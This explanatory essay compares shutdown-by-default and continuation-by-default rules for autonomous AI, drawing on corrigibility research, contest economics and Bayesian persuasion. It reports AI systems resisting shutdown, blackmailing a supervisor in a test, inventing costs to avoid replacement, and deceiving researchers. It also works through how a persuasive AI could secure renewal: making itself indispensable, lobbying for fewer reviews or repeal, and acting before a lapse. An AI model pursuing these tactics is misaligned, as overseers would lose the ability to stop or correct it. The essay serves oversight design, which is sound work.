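# How a shutdown-by-default rule changes what a persuasive AI must achieve

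## What does a shutdown-by-default rule change?

An AI system that works for weeks or months, placing orders or running code without a person approving each step, needs some rule about when it stops. Under a continuation-by-default rule, the AI keeps running unless its overseers, the people with authority over it, decide to stop it. Under a shutdown-by-default rule, the AI stops at the end of a set period unless its overseers renew its permission to run for another. Railways have long used the same idea in the dead man's pedal, which brakes the train when the driver's foot comes off.

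The European Union's AI Act is an example of continuation by default, because a high-risk system keeps running unless someone intervenes. Article 14 requires that a person overseeing such a system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar means. *The Law of Stop* (2026) says this is the only provision in the Act that requires developers to build in the capacity to halt. OpenAI has moved part of the way towards shutdown by default. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. Unless staff identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. The pause still depends on a person, so if the responder missed the alert, the agent would presumably keep running. OpenAI says it is aiming for "fully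 autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### One system under both rules

Suppose a firm uses an AI to plan routes, book lorries and reorder stock. Four managers review it on the last working day of each month, and they need a majority either to keep it running or to shut it down. Assume that the shutdown mechanism works and that the AI cannot tamper with it. The AI can influence the managers only through what it tells and shows them.

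| What the managers do at the review date | Continuation by default | Shutdown by default |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to run it | Runs | Runs |
| Agree to stop it | Stops | Stops |
| Split evenly | Runs | Stops |
| Postpone the decision | Runs | Stops |
| Never meet | Runs | Stops |

The rule changes the outcome only in the last three rows, where the managers reach no decision. There, the same people with the same evidence and opinions get opposite results under the two rules. If a firm's managers always met and always found a majority, switching rules would change nothing, provided the rule itself did not sway their votes. Real committees do split and postpone decisions, and how often they do so largely determines how much the default matters.

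### The shutdown problem

An AI that pursues a goal will usually get further with it by staying on. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from this problem and calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction anyway. The paper sets four conditions for such a system. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, so any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

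The obvious fixes, rewarding shutdown and penalizing deception, can both create bad incentives. If the reward for shutting down once someone presses the button is too small, the agent has reason to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent has reason to get the button pressed, and might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people's beliefs that fall outside the designers' definition of deception. This problem matters a good deal for an AI whose only tool is persuasion.

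Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, restates the task as an engineering puzzle for decision theorists. The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, that tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing, and that otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement is what makes the puzzle hard, since a useless agent could meet the others easily. (Talk of what an agent "wants" is shorthand here, as it is for Thornley: the agent acts as if it wanted something.)

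The default affects the ban on causing a stop as well as the ban on preventing one. An agent that prefers to stop has to alarm its overseers enough to make them act if the default is continuation, but under shutdown by default it only has to give them no reason to renew. Doing its job badly for a month might be enough, which would be a nuisance for the firm but much milder than deliberate harm.

### What the AI gains by persuading

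In Thornley's model, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability *g*. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to *h*. His First Theorem covers agents that meet six conditions. These include having consistent preferences, thinking at least one step ahead, and not caring, for its own sake, whether they have interfered with the button. Any such agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent the pressing, however small the drop from *g* to *f*, because interfering has no downside for the agent in this version of the model.

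Under Thornley's Third Theorem, an agent that is at all patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now for more later, will in some cases give up part of its goal early on to influence the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. The firm can hardly avoid this problem by choosing an impatient logistics AI, because one with no patience would never build up stock ahead of a busy season.

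Thornley's button makes continuation the default, since the agent keeps running if nobody presses it. But the model still applies to the monthly review if *g* is the chance that the AI stops at the review date for any reason, including a lapse. In an invented example, the four managers, left to themselves, agree to run the AI in 70 months out of 100, agree to stop it in 5, and reach no decision in 25. Then *g* is 5% under continuation by default and 30% under shutdown by default, where the 25 undecided months also end in a stop.

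Suppose the AI now prepares a persuasive briefing before each meeting, and the managers then agree to run the AI in 84 of 100 months, agree to stop it in 4 and reach no decision in 12. Under continuation by default, the briefing lowers the chance of a stop by one percentage point, from 5% to 4%. Under shutdown by default, it lowers the chance by 14 points, from 30% to 16%.

A result of Soares and colleagues shows how much effort such a gain would justify. Write *W* for what the agent gets from running on rather than stopping, after it has paid for its persuasion, and χ for the price of the persuasion. In their model, persuading pays when

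(*g* − *f*) × *W* > (1 − *g*) × χ.

The right-hand side contains 1 − *g* because what the AI gives up for its briefing is a pure loss only when the AI would have stayed on anyway. With the numbers above, the AI would give up as much as about 1% of *W* under continuation by default, and up to 20% of *W* under shutdown by default. Shutdown by default affects both sides of the inequality by making persuasion more effective and reducing the number of months in which the effort is wasted.

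This does not hold for every kind of persuasion. Suppose the AI can only sow doubt, so that agreed stops fall from 5 months to 1 and undecided months rise from 25 to 29. The AI gains four percentage points under continuation by default. It gains nothing under shutdown by default, because a doubtful committee lets the permission lapse just as a hostile one does. In general, the gain under shutdown by default equals the gain under continuation by default plus any reduction in the share of undecided months. The rule therefore makes winning agreement more valuable and confusing people less valuable. The AI must also win agreement again every month, which changes its long-run odds.

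All of this assumes that the agent prefers to stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that Thornley's result shows much about agents whose overseers have asked them to stop. When people urgently ask a system to shut down, their request is evidence that something bad will happen if it stays on, and an agent that cares at all about human preferences may then prefer to stop. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

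The objection has more force against the button than against a lapse, because a lapse need not involve a request. When the managers cancel their meeting because two of them are on holiday, the AI learns nothing about whether its work is dangerous. It may believe, correctly, that the managers would have renewed if they had met. An agent that defers to every explicit request could therefore still see good reason to lobby for renewal in the week before the expiry date.

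### Why persuasion becomes the main route

Soares and colleagues list several ways a capable agent might avoid being stopped: disable the shutdown code, physically keep people from the button, manipulate the programmers psychologically, or build new agents that have no button. Under continuation by default, much of this amounts to keeping the managers' decision to stop the system from reaching it, since an agent that blocks the message keeps running. Under shutdown by default, cutting the line between the managers and the machine would only guarantee that it shuts down. The AI needs the managers to act to keep it running, and once it can't tamper with the timer, it has to influence their judgement.

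An AI can win renewal by means other than argument. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, name threats, deception and the withholding of information as the main worries about manipulation around shutdown. They also describe an agent that obeys every instruction but avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. If switching off the logistics AI would leave lorries standing in the yard, a sensible manager will renew it whatever its faults. Carey and Everitt therefore require an agent to be "cautious", meaning that people can shut it down without ending up worse off than some neutral level. Shutdown by default does nothing to ensure this, and it gives the AI more reason to make people depend on it, because dependence now leads to renewal.

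The rule does help with inattention. Carey and Everitt call a human "vigilant" if they request a stop whenever letting the agent continue would do more harm than stopping it. In their model the human has to ask for the stop, so an absent human fails this test whenever a stop is needed. But they note that a person who always requests a stop is vigilant, however little they know. A shutdown-by-default rule in effect turns an absent overseer into someone who always requests a stop.

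Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that leaving shutdown to people works well only if they can judge whether the AI should stop and then act on that judgement, even though they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. Shutdown by default guards against overseers who see the danger and fail to act, but not against those who judge wrongly, or who judge rightly and renew the AI anyway because it saves them money.

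### Do current models resist a stop?

The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns sabotage. Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test to be the one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Each model ran a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the thirteen, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above any other instruction.

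Thorstad advises against reading much into these figures. They come from one task in one study, and nothing harmful depended on the task. Most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model, and the other twelve could equally be evidence against a widespread tendency. Clearer instructions also seem to remove the behaviour. *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports a similar test by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the model was told in advance to allow the shutdown. It reached 100% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over the maths and explained how to comply, and it stayed there when the prompt added that a newer model would replace this one. The model's written reasoning showed that it often mistook the shutdown notice for part of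 the puzzle.

The DeepMind team does not rule out some mild preference for staying on. A commenter on their post objected that a model may well recognize that avoiding shutdown would serve its task but give more weight to an explicit order. That seems right, and it leaves the question open for models that weigh orders differently. A more basic limit of the experiments is that the models were dealing with a script and had nobody to persuade.

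A closer example is an Anthropic test that Thorstad recounts. Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. The model's position was much like that of an AI awaiting renewal, because the shutdown was already scheduled and would happen unless a human cancelled it.

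*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary argument. The study asked 23 models whether to replace a deployed AI with a candidate that scored slightly better on average. Each model answered 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. Most models reversed themselves in more than 40% of scenarios, arguing against the upgrade when it would replace them and for it when they were the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. In the deployed role, models invented switching costs and operational risks that they dismissed in the other role, most often when the candidate's lead was under two percentage points.

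Some of this may be role-play, since the prompt assigned each model a side and a model might argue for any side it is given. The motive hardly matters to the four managers, because on the last working day of each month they would still be reading a case for renewal that relied on costs the system had made up. It would rely on them most in the months when the decision was close.

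## Must the AI win every renewal, or is one win enough?

Suppose the four managers review the routing AI every month for a year, and each month's result is independent of the others. Using the invented monthly figures, an AI that sends no briefings has a 54% chance of still running after twelve reviews under continuation by default, and a 1.4% chance under shutdown by default. If it sends a briefing before every meeting, the chances rise to 61% and 12%.

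Roughly speaking, an AI under shutdown by default has to win every renewal vote. Under continuation by default it faces fewer votes, but one win still isn't enough, because it has to defeat every serious proposal to stop it and a single loss ends its run.

### Counting the contests

The monthly meeting hides this difference, since it puts the AI to a vote equally often under both rules. A firm whose AI runs by default may well hold no regular review, and may consider a stop only when somebody proposes one. Let *q* be the chance that a serious proposal comes up in a given period, and *s* the chance that the AI defeats it. The AI stops only if a proposal comes up and succeeds, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *s*). Its chance of surviving *T* periods is therefore

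(1 − *q*(1 − *s*))^*T*.

Under shutdown by default, if the overseers grant each renewal with chance *r*, the AI's chance of surviving *T* periods is *r*^*T*.

Over twelve monthly periods with *q* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.7, the AI faces about one proposal and has a 69% chance of surviving the year. (These numbers, like the other probabilities in the worked examples, are illustrative and not based on data.) Under shutdown by default with *r* = 0.9, its chance falls to 28%, because winning twelve votes at 90% each is much less likely than winning one or two at 70%. But if *r* is 0.99, its chance is 89%, which is higher than when it ran by default.

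For any number of periods, the two rules are equally strict when *r* = 1 − *q*(1 − *s*), which is 0.97 here. If the overseers grant more than 97 in 100 renewals, the renewal rule is the weaker check, and a committee that votes on the same question every month could easily exceed that rate.

| Chance of a proposal each month (*q*) | Chance the AI defeats it (*s*) | Survival over 12 months, continuation by default | Break-even renewal rate |
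|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 93% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 70% | 69% | 97% |
| 10% | 95% | 94% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 14% | 85% |

If someone at a firm proposes a stop every other month, the firm already has a strong check, and replacing it with a renewal vote that passes nine times in ten would weaken oversight. Almost any renewal vote would strengthen oversight at a firm where nobody ever proposes a stop. The comparison also depends on how persuasive the AI is. If it gets better at defeating proposals (the third row), even a fairly lax renewal vote becomes the stricter check.

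Here the renewal vote replaces the managers' proposals to stop the AI, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that the same people, with the same opinions, never stop the AI less often under shutdown by default. If the managers can still propose a stop in the middle of a month, the AI has to get past both, and even with *r* = 0.99 its chance of surviving the year falls to 0.99^12 × 0.97^12, or 61.5%. A lax renewal vote does harm only when it leads people to stop objecting at other times. This could happen without anyone intending it. For example, a dispatcher who notices something odd on the 9th might leave it for the review on the 30th, where it could get little attention.

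### A siege with many battles

Economists have studied contests like this, in which a defender must win on every front and an attacker needs to win on only one. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses the case where all the fronts are contested at once. The defender is at a considerable disadvantage and sometimes surrenders without any effort. With enough fronts, its expected payoff is zero even if it has an advantage on each of them.

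In *Fight or Flight?*, Deck and Sheremeta (2012) modeled and then tested a contest whose battles come one after another, as monthly renewals do. In each battle both sides choose how much to spend, the bigger spender wins, and neither gets its money back. The defender must win all *n* battles to collect a prize worth *v*_D, while the attacker needs only one win to collect *v*_A. An AI that wants to stay on is in the defender's position, and an overseer who wants it stopped is in the attacker's.

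The solution comes from working backwards from the last battle. There the attacker is willing to spend up to *v*_A, so the defender can expect to gain only *v*_D − *v*_A. That is all the defender has to fight for in the battle before, which reduces its expected gain by another *v*_A, and so on back to the first battle. The defender should fight only if *v*_D is greater than (*n* − 1) × *v*_A, because otherwise nothing is left to fight for in the first battle and it should give up at once. In an endless series it should always give up, since each win returns it to the same position, minus what it spent.

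In a laboratory experiment, 96 students played the game for money, with a prize of 50 tokens for the attacker. When the defender's prize was 150 tokens and there were three battles, defenders won all three 41% of the time, compared with 31% in theory. With a fourth battle, their success rate fell to 27%. In theory, they should then have surrendered immediately, but they spent nothing in fewer than 5% of the battles where surrender was predicted.

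So adding rounds does hurt the side that must win them all, but it would be rash to expect a long series of renewals to stop an AI from trying to persuade altogether. The students kept fighting when they should have quit, and the routing AI has better reason to fight than they did. Their prize came only after the last battle, while each renewal gives the AI another month of booking lorries whatever happens later. The discouragement the theory predicts should be strongest for an AI whose goal can be achieved only after many renewals. The comparison also fits overseers loosely, because most of them are judges who would be glad to renew a system that works, while an attacker gains from every breach.

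Deck and Sheremeta observed that many attackers saved their effort for one big assault. In nearly half of the longer contests, the largest attack was at least ten times the size of the next largest, while defenders had to spread their spending fairly evenly. Overseers could also concentrate their effort, by choosing one month at random for a thorough audit. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of passing that audit and a 99% chance of passing each of the other eleven monthly reviews. Its chance of surviving the year is 45%, against 89% if all twelve reviews are lax. If it can't tell which month the overseers picked, it has to be ready for the audit every time.

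### Renewals that stand or fall together

The formula *r*^*T* treats each renewal as independent of the others. Real renewals involve the same people looking at the same system, so a group that renewed in January will probably renew in February.

Ignoring this can lead to very bad forecasts. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an essay on forecasting errors, describes how the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in August 2015. Silver reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% each would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Multiplying the chances works as long as each one is the chance of passing a stage given that all the earlier stages were passed. People tend to use the chances they would have assigned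 at the outset, which makes their answer too low.

The same mistake makes renewal rules look stricter than they are. Suppose half of all overseer groups always renew, and the other half renew with chance 0.8 each time. The average renewal rate in the first round is 0.9. After twelve rounds, all of the first half are still running their AIs, as are 0.8^12, or about 7%, of the second half. Overall survival is 53%, whereas the simple formula gave 28%. After three years it is 50%, whereas the formula gives 2%. For any mixture of groups like this with a given average rate, actual survival is at least as high as the simple formula gives, and the gap grows as the groups differ more.

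Demographers know this pattern. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, showed that when a population mixes two groups with different constant risks, the overall failure rate falls over time because the higher-risk group drops out first. For example, released prisoners reoffend at a declining rate. Each of them may be gradually reforming, but it could equally be that some reformed on the day of release and the others, who never will, soon return to prison. In one version of the model, which researchers first used to study people changing jobs, one group has no risk of failure, like the groups that always renew.

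In the example, the renewal rate among AIs that are still running climbs from 90% in the first round to 95% in the sixth and 98% in the twelfth. The rate rises because the stricter groups of overseers let their AIs lapse, which removes those AIs from the count. An observer could wrongly conclude that the overseers were getting lazy or the AIs more persuasive. More worryingly, about 94% of the AIs that survive the year answer to overseers who would never have refused them.

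Correlation also helps an AI that runs by default, but much less. If half the groups never stop their AI and the rest have a 6% chance of stopping it each month, the average monthly risk is still 3%, but survival over the year rises from 69% to 74%. The gap between the two rules shrinks from 41 percentage points to about 20. Much of the apparent advantage of shutdown by default therefore depends on whether anyone is willing to refuse renewal and whether the decision ever reaches that person.

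Rotation would help with the second part. If each renewal went to a group drawn at random from the whole pool, the AI would meet a stricter group about half the time, and its chance of surviving the year would drop back to 28%. That figure is the ideal case, because new reviewers would still read the same briefings and perhaps their predecessors' favourable notes.

### How long a win lasts

Renewals can also be linked because the AI's last argument can still influence the people who heard it. For most people this influence seems to fade with time, whereas an overseer who weighed evidence perfectly would stay persuaded until new evidence appeared. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to change their minds. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

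A smaller experiment points the other way. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was larger after two weeks than immediately after the conversation. But the study's index also rose in the control condition, so the gap between conditions widened only from 0.11 to 0.13, and the difference at two weeks was barely significant. The result is better evidence that moral persuasion can last two weeks than that it grows over that time.

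Neither study involved managers deciding about a machine they use every day. If the political figures carry over, roughly 40% of a briefing's effect would remain at the next monthly meeting, when the AI would send another briefing. If the effects simply add up, which is a guess, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single briefing (1 divided by 0.6). Still, fading is unlikely to matter much when the AI can renew its influence every month. It matters more when renewals are far apart, and after a lapse, when the AI can no longer say anything.

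### Who gets to try again?

Everything so far has assumed that a stop is final. When the overseers wrongly renew, the next review gives them another chance within a month. Under continuation by default they can try again too, but someone has to raise the matter, and a person who has just lost that argument may not be keen to reopen it. Among Deck and Sheremeta's students, each successful defence made the next one more likely. (Some of that may be selection again, since the pairs with the fiercest attackers finished early.)

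The effect of a stop depends on whether the overseers can restart the AI. Let *a* be the chance that they do so in each period after a stop. In the long run, restarts balance stops, so the share of periods in which the AI runs equals *a* divided by (*a* + the chance of a stop). With a 10% chance of a lapse under shutdown by default and a 3% chance of a stop under continuation by default, the shares are as follows.

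| Chance of a restart each month (*a*) | Share of months running, shutdown by default | Share of months running, continuation by default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 63% |
| 30% | 75% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

In the last row, a lapsed AI can apply every month on the same terms as a running one. It therefore no longer needs to win every vote, since each loss keeps it shut down for only one month. If the firm wants a refusal to have more effect, it has to make it harder for the AI to return than to stay on, for example by barring a new application for six months.

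Restarting a model is usually possible. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never delete a retired model completely. Some models leave the public app but keep running, and at least one company keeps its old ones in cold storage. *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* argues that researchers have detailed models of shutdown but no theory of the human conditions that keep a system off afterwards. It notes that Conitzer's framework for shutdown requires deliberate human judgement for reactivation. A restart that happens by default, for example because a software update switches everything back on, would not meet that requirement.

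A lapsed AI cannot argue for its own return, but other people can. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, users were still campaigning for its return eight months later. One supporter posted that they had been there every single day. This was an ordinary product retirement, and the campaign had not brought the model back, but it suggests that some users stay attached to a system long after it has stopped. Overseers who let a popular AI lapse will probably face requests to restore it.

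A developer can also return with a different model. OpenAI reportedly dropped a planned release after the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Such a refusal applies to only one version, so the company can still put forward the next. A renewal rule needs to specify whether a retrained successor counts as a new applicant or as the old one trying again. If every new version counts as a new applicant, earlier refusals will have little effect.

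### Wins that need to happen only once

An AI that has to win twelve votes a year would benefit from facing fewer. It could argue for quarterly reviews, which sound harmless and which busy managers might welcome. With *r* = 0.9, moving from twelve renewals to four raises its chance of surviving the year from 28% to 66%, close to what it had when it ran by default. Three months of evidence might justify somewhat closer scrutiny at each review, but to be as strict as the monthly votes, the refusal rate would have to nearly triple, from 10% to 27%.

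The managers might have good reasons to agree. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for the prompts that ask a person to approve an agent's actions, and calls the right balance an unresolved research question. People approve mechanically if there are too many prompts, but if there are too few, one may arrive after an irreversible step. If monthly votes have become a formality at *r* = 0.99 and a proper quarterly review would lower *r* to 0.8, the longer interval cuts the AI's chance of surviving the year from 89% to 41%. The same request can thus help either side, so the managers would be wise to work out the numbers themselves before taking the AI's advice.

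The AI would gain more from automatic renewal. If permission renews unless a manager objects, the firm has returned to continuation by default, whatever it calls the arrangement. A milder version lets the AI keep running while a decision is pending, so if the managers postpone, the AI stays on instead of shutting down. Both have respectable precedents in drug regulation. Abreu Advogados' *New rules on the validity of marketing authorisations for medicinal products* explains that a medicine's authorisation stays valid if the regulator is late in deciding on its renewal, and that after one renewal it normally has no end date.

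Finally, the overseers can repeal the rule. The European Union has abolished renewals for most veterinary medicines, as HMA's *Renewals* records, and EFPIA (2026), the pharmaceutical industry's European association, expects it to do the same for human medicines. If the chance of repeal is 5% at each of twelve renewals, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. So an AI that is unlikely to win every renewal may still have quite a good chance of winning a single vote to abolish them.

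That 46% assumes that the AI, or someone on its side, is around to make the case all twelve times. Suppose instead that each renewal decision has a 5% chance of ending in repeal, an 85% chance of ending in ordinary renewal and a 10% chance of ending in a lapse. The AI then often lapses before it wins repeal, and the chance of repeal within the year is 29%. If the AI faces only the 3% monthly risk of shutdown under continuation by default after repeal, it has a 37% chance of still running at the end of the year, compared with 28% if repeal were impossible. Over three years, the figures are 14% and 2%.

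Independence matters here too, but in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of Silver's mistake: listing many ways something could happen can make it look too likely. If nine groups in ten would never repeal the rule and the tenth had a 50% chance of repealing it at every renewal, the average would still be 5% per renewal, but the chance of repeal within the year would be only 10%. Stable differences between overseers therefore make it easier for an AI to keep winning renewals and harder for it to get the rule repealed. A firm can further lower the risk of repeal by giving the power to change the rule to people who don't sit on the renewal committee and don't receive the AI's briefings.

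Some one-off wins can't be undone. GPT-4o's supporters have recently asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that it would survive without the company running it. Once outsiders hold copies of a system's weights, the copies will keep running even if the original overseers let their permission lapse.

### Harm within one period

The chance of surviving the year is a slightly misleading measure, because overseers care about what the AI does while it runs. In the first comparison, shutdown by default with *r* = 0.9 cut that chance from 69% to 28%, but it cut the AI's average running time over the year only from 9.9 months to 6.5. If each month of running carries a 1% risk of some irreversible harm, the risk over the year falls from 9.4% to 6.2%. That reduction of about a third is worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the drop in the chance of survival.

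The rule also works better against slow plans than quick ones. A plan that needs twelve renewals has a 28% chance of getting them all, compared with 90% for a plan that needs only one. A plan that fits inside the current period needs no renewal at all. An AI that expects to be shut down soon may therefore have reason to hurry, because the rule makes waiting riskier.

Shortening the interval helps only up to a point, because the routing AI could cancel a supplier's contract in an afternoon and no firm would hold a renewal meeting twice a day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes keeping approval prompts for consequential actions, along with a way to revoke an agent's authority partway through a task. Under that proposal, a manager at the firm would have to sign off before the AI ended any contract, regardless of when the next review was due.

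## Does the default matter to an overseer who weighs evidence correctly?

So far the chance that the managers renew has been an invented number. In practice it depends on what the AI shows them and how sure they need to be. The simplest case is an overseer who makes no mistakes in reasoning. The default affects this overseer's decision only if departing from it has a downside for them, such as effort or blame. But even a small downside can change the AI's chances a lot.

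### Persuading a judge who reasons correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that even a perfect reasoner can be talked into something false. In its model, a sender chooses what evidence to produce. A receiver sees the result, updates by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) and picks an action. The sender can't lie about the result, and the receiver knows exactly how the sender chose the evidence.

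"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor trying to convince a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The judge considers both kinds of wrong verdict equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction even if the defendant is innocent. He chooses which tests to run and whom to question, but he must by law report every result. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time.

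The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

There is a limit to this. A correct reasoner's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief she started with, her prior. Call the prior *m* and the belief threshold *t*. If the sender succeeds with probability *s*, and every success requires a belief of at least *t*, the successes alone contribute at least *s* × *t* to the average. That can't be more than *m*, so

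*s* ≤ *m*/*t*.

The prosecutor reaches this limit, 0.3/0.5 = 60%, by leaving the judge exactly at her threshold when he succeeds and certain of innocence when he fails. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, describe the prior as a "probability budget". Each success uses some of it, and raising the judge's confidence above her threshold uses more than necessary.

### Two rules, two thresholds

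Now put the routing AI in the prosecutor's place, and suppose that the four managers share one opinion and vote as one. Running a safe AI for another month gains the firm *b*, running an unsafe one loses *l*, and stopping gives 0. (A lapse can also cause losses of its own, which this leaves out.) If the AI is safe with probability *p*, running it is worth *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *l*. The managers should therefore run it when *p* is at least

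*l*/(*b* + *l*).

The default doesn't appear in this formula, so the managers have the same threshold under both rules, and the AI has the same chance of persuading them.

That changes if the managers bear a cost of acting, *k*, whenever they depart from the default. Perhaps someone has to sign a form and answer for the decision later. Under continuation by default, stopping the AI costs them *k*, so they put up with a somewhat riskier system and run it when *p* is at least

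(*l* − *k*)/(*b* + *l*).

Under shutdown by default, renewing costs them *k*, and the threshold becomes

(*l* + *k*)/(*b* + *l*).

With *b* = *l* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6. If *k* were larger than *l*, the managers would leave even a certainly unsafe AI running under continuation by default. If *k* were larger than *b*, they would let even a certainly safe AI be shut down under shutdown by default. For *k* = 0.2, the AI's best possible chances are:

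| Prior probability that the AI is safe | No cost of acting | Continuation by default | Shutdown by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 17% |
| 30% | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 100%, by silence | 100%, by silence | 83% |
| 70% | 100%, by silence | 100%, by silence | 100%, by silence |

When the prior is below both thresholds, switching to shutdown by default always cuts the AI's best chance of being run by the same proportion, here a third. At a prior of 50%, the AI can keep quiet under continuation by default, because the managers will run it anyway and evidence could only hurt its case. Under shutdown by default it has to produce evidence, which will go against it one time in six. At a prior of 70%, the default makes no difference.

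With the best briefing, only unsafe systems lose out from shutdown by default. If 30 of 100 AIs are safe, matching a prior of 30%, all 30 run under either rule because the best briefing never counts against a safe AI. Under continuation by default, 45 unsafe ones also run, compared with 20 under shutdown by default. With a clumsier briefing, some safe systems would lose their renewal too.

However, reading such a briefing does the managers no good. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) point out in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* that a sender who persuades optimally leaves the receiver no better off than with no information at all. With no cost of acting, the managers run 30 safe AIs and 30 unsafe ones, and the gains and losses cancel, so they do only as well as if they had refused all 100.

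Kamenica and Gentzkow use "default action" for what the receiver would do without further evidence, which may differ from what happens if the receiver does nothing. At a prior of 30%, for example, managers with no further evidence would stop the AI even under continuation by default, where stopping it takes effort. The AI can gain from persuasion only if the managers would otherwise stop it.

The managers may also have more than two options. Aybas and Turkel study a receiver who can stay with a safe default or choose among several risky actions, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI is fit only to plan routes, a 20% chance that it is fit only to order stock, and a 50% chance that it is fit for neither. The managers want 60% confidence before they license it for either job. If they offer only a routing licence, the AI's best chance of staying on is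 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If they offer both licences, it is 0.3/0.6 + 0.2/0.6, or 83%. An AI that mainly needs to stay on in some role would therefore do well to ask the managers to offer several limited licences. The firm might reasonably agree, since each licence confines the AI to work it is probably fit for.

### Asking again adds nothing

Suppose the AI's January briefing raises the managers' probability that it is safe to exactly 60%, their threshold for renewing it under shutdown by default. If they learn nothing new after that, their estimate stays at 60% and they renew every month through December. With a prior of 30%, the AI's chance of surviving the whole year is therefore 50%, the same as its chance of surviving the first vote. Treating the twelve votes as independent would give 0.02%.

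Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, analyse an advisor who earns a fee each time an investor invests. The investor decides afresh in every period. They prove that once the investor is willing to invest, the advisor gains nothing by saying more, because the investor is already certain to invest this period and the advisor can reveal the same information later if necessary. Similarly, an AI that has won its first renewal has no reason to tell the managers anything more while they remain persuaded.

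Even if the AI can return after a refusal with a new briefing every day until the managers agree, its chance of ever getting them to 60% is still at most 50%. If the briefings end as soon as the managers reach 60%, their final belief, averaged over the cases where the AI succeeds and the cases where it never does, must still equal the prior of 30%. Success in more than half of all cases would put that average above 30%.

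So against overseers who reason correctly, one win is enough until something new turns up.

### What makes a later renewal a real test

The most obvious complication is evidence that the AI didn't choose. An AI that has briefed the managers as well as it can leaves them right at their threshold, where any bad sign will change their minds. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who has just seen an incriminating result would benefit from even a little more information.

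Suppose an independent audit each month catches an unsafe AI 10% of the time and never flags a safe one. In the earlier example, 30 safe and 20 unsafe AIs win their first renewal under shutdown by default. After twelve audits, all the safe ones are still running, but only five or six of the unsafe ones are. Under continuation by default, 45 unsafe AIs start the year and about 13 finish it. The audits remove most of the unsafe AIs under either rule, since managers act on the results in both cases. The renewal date helps mainly if it prompts someone to carry out the audit.

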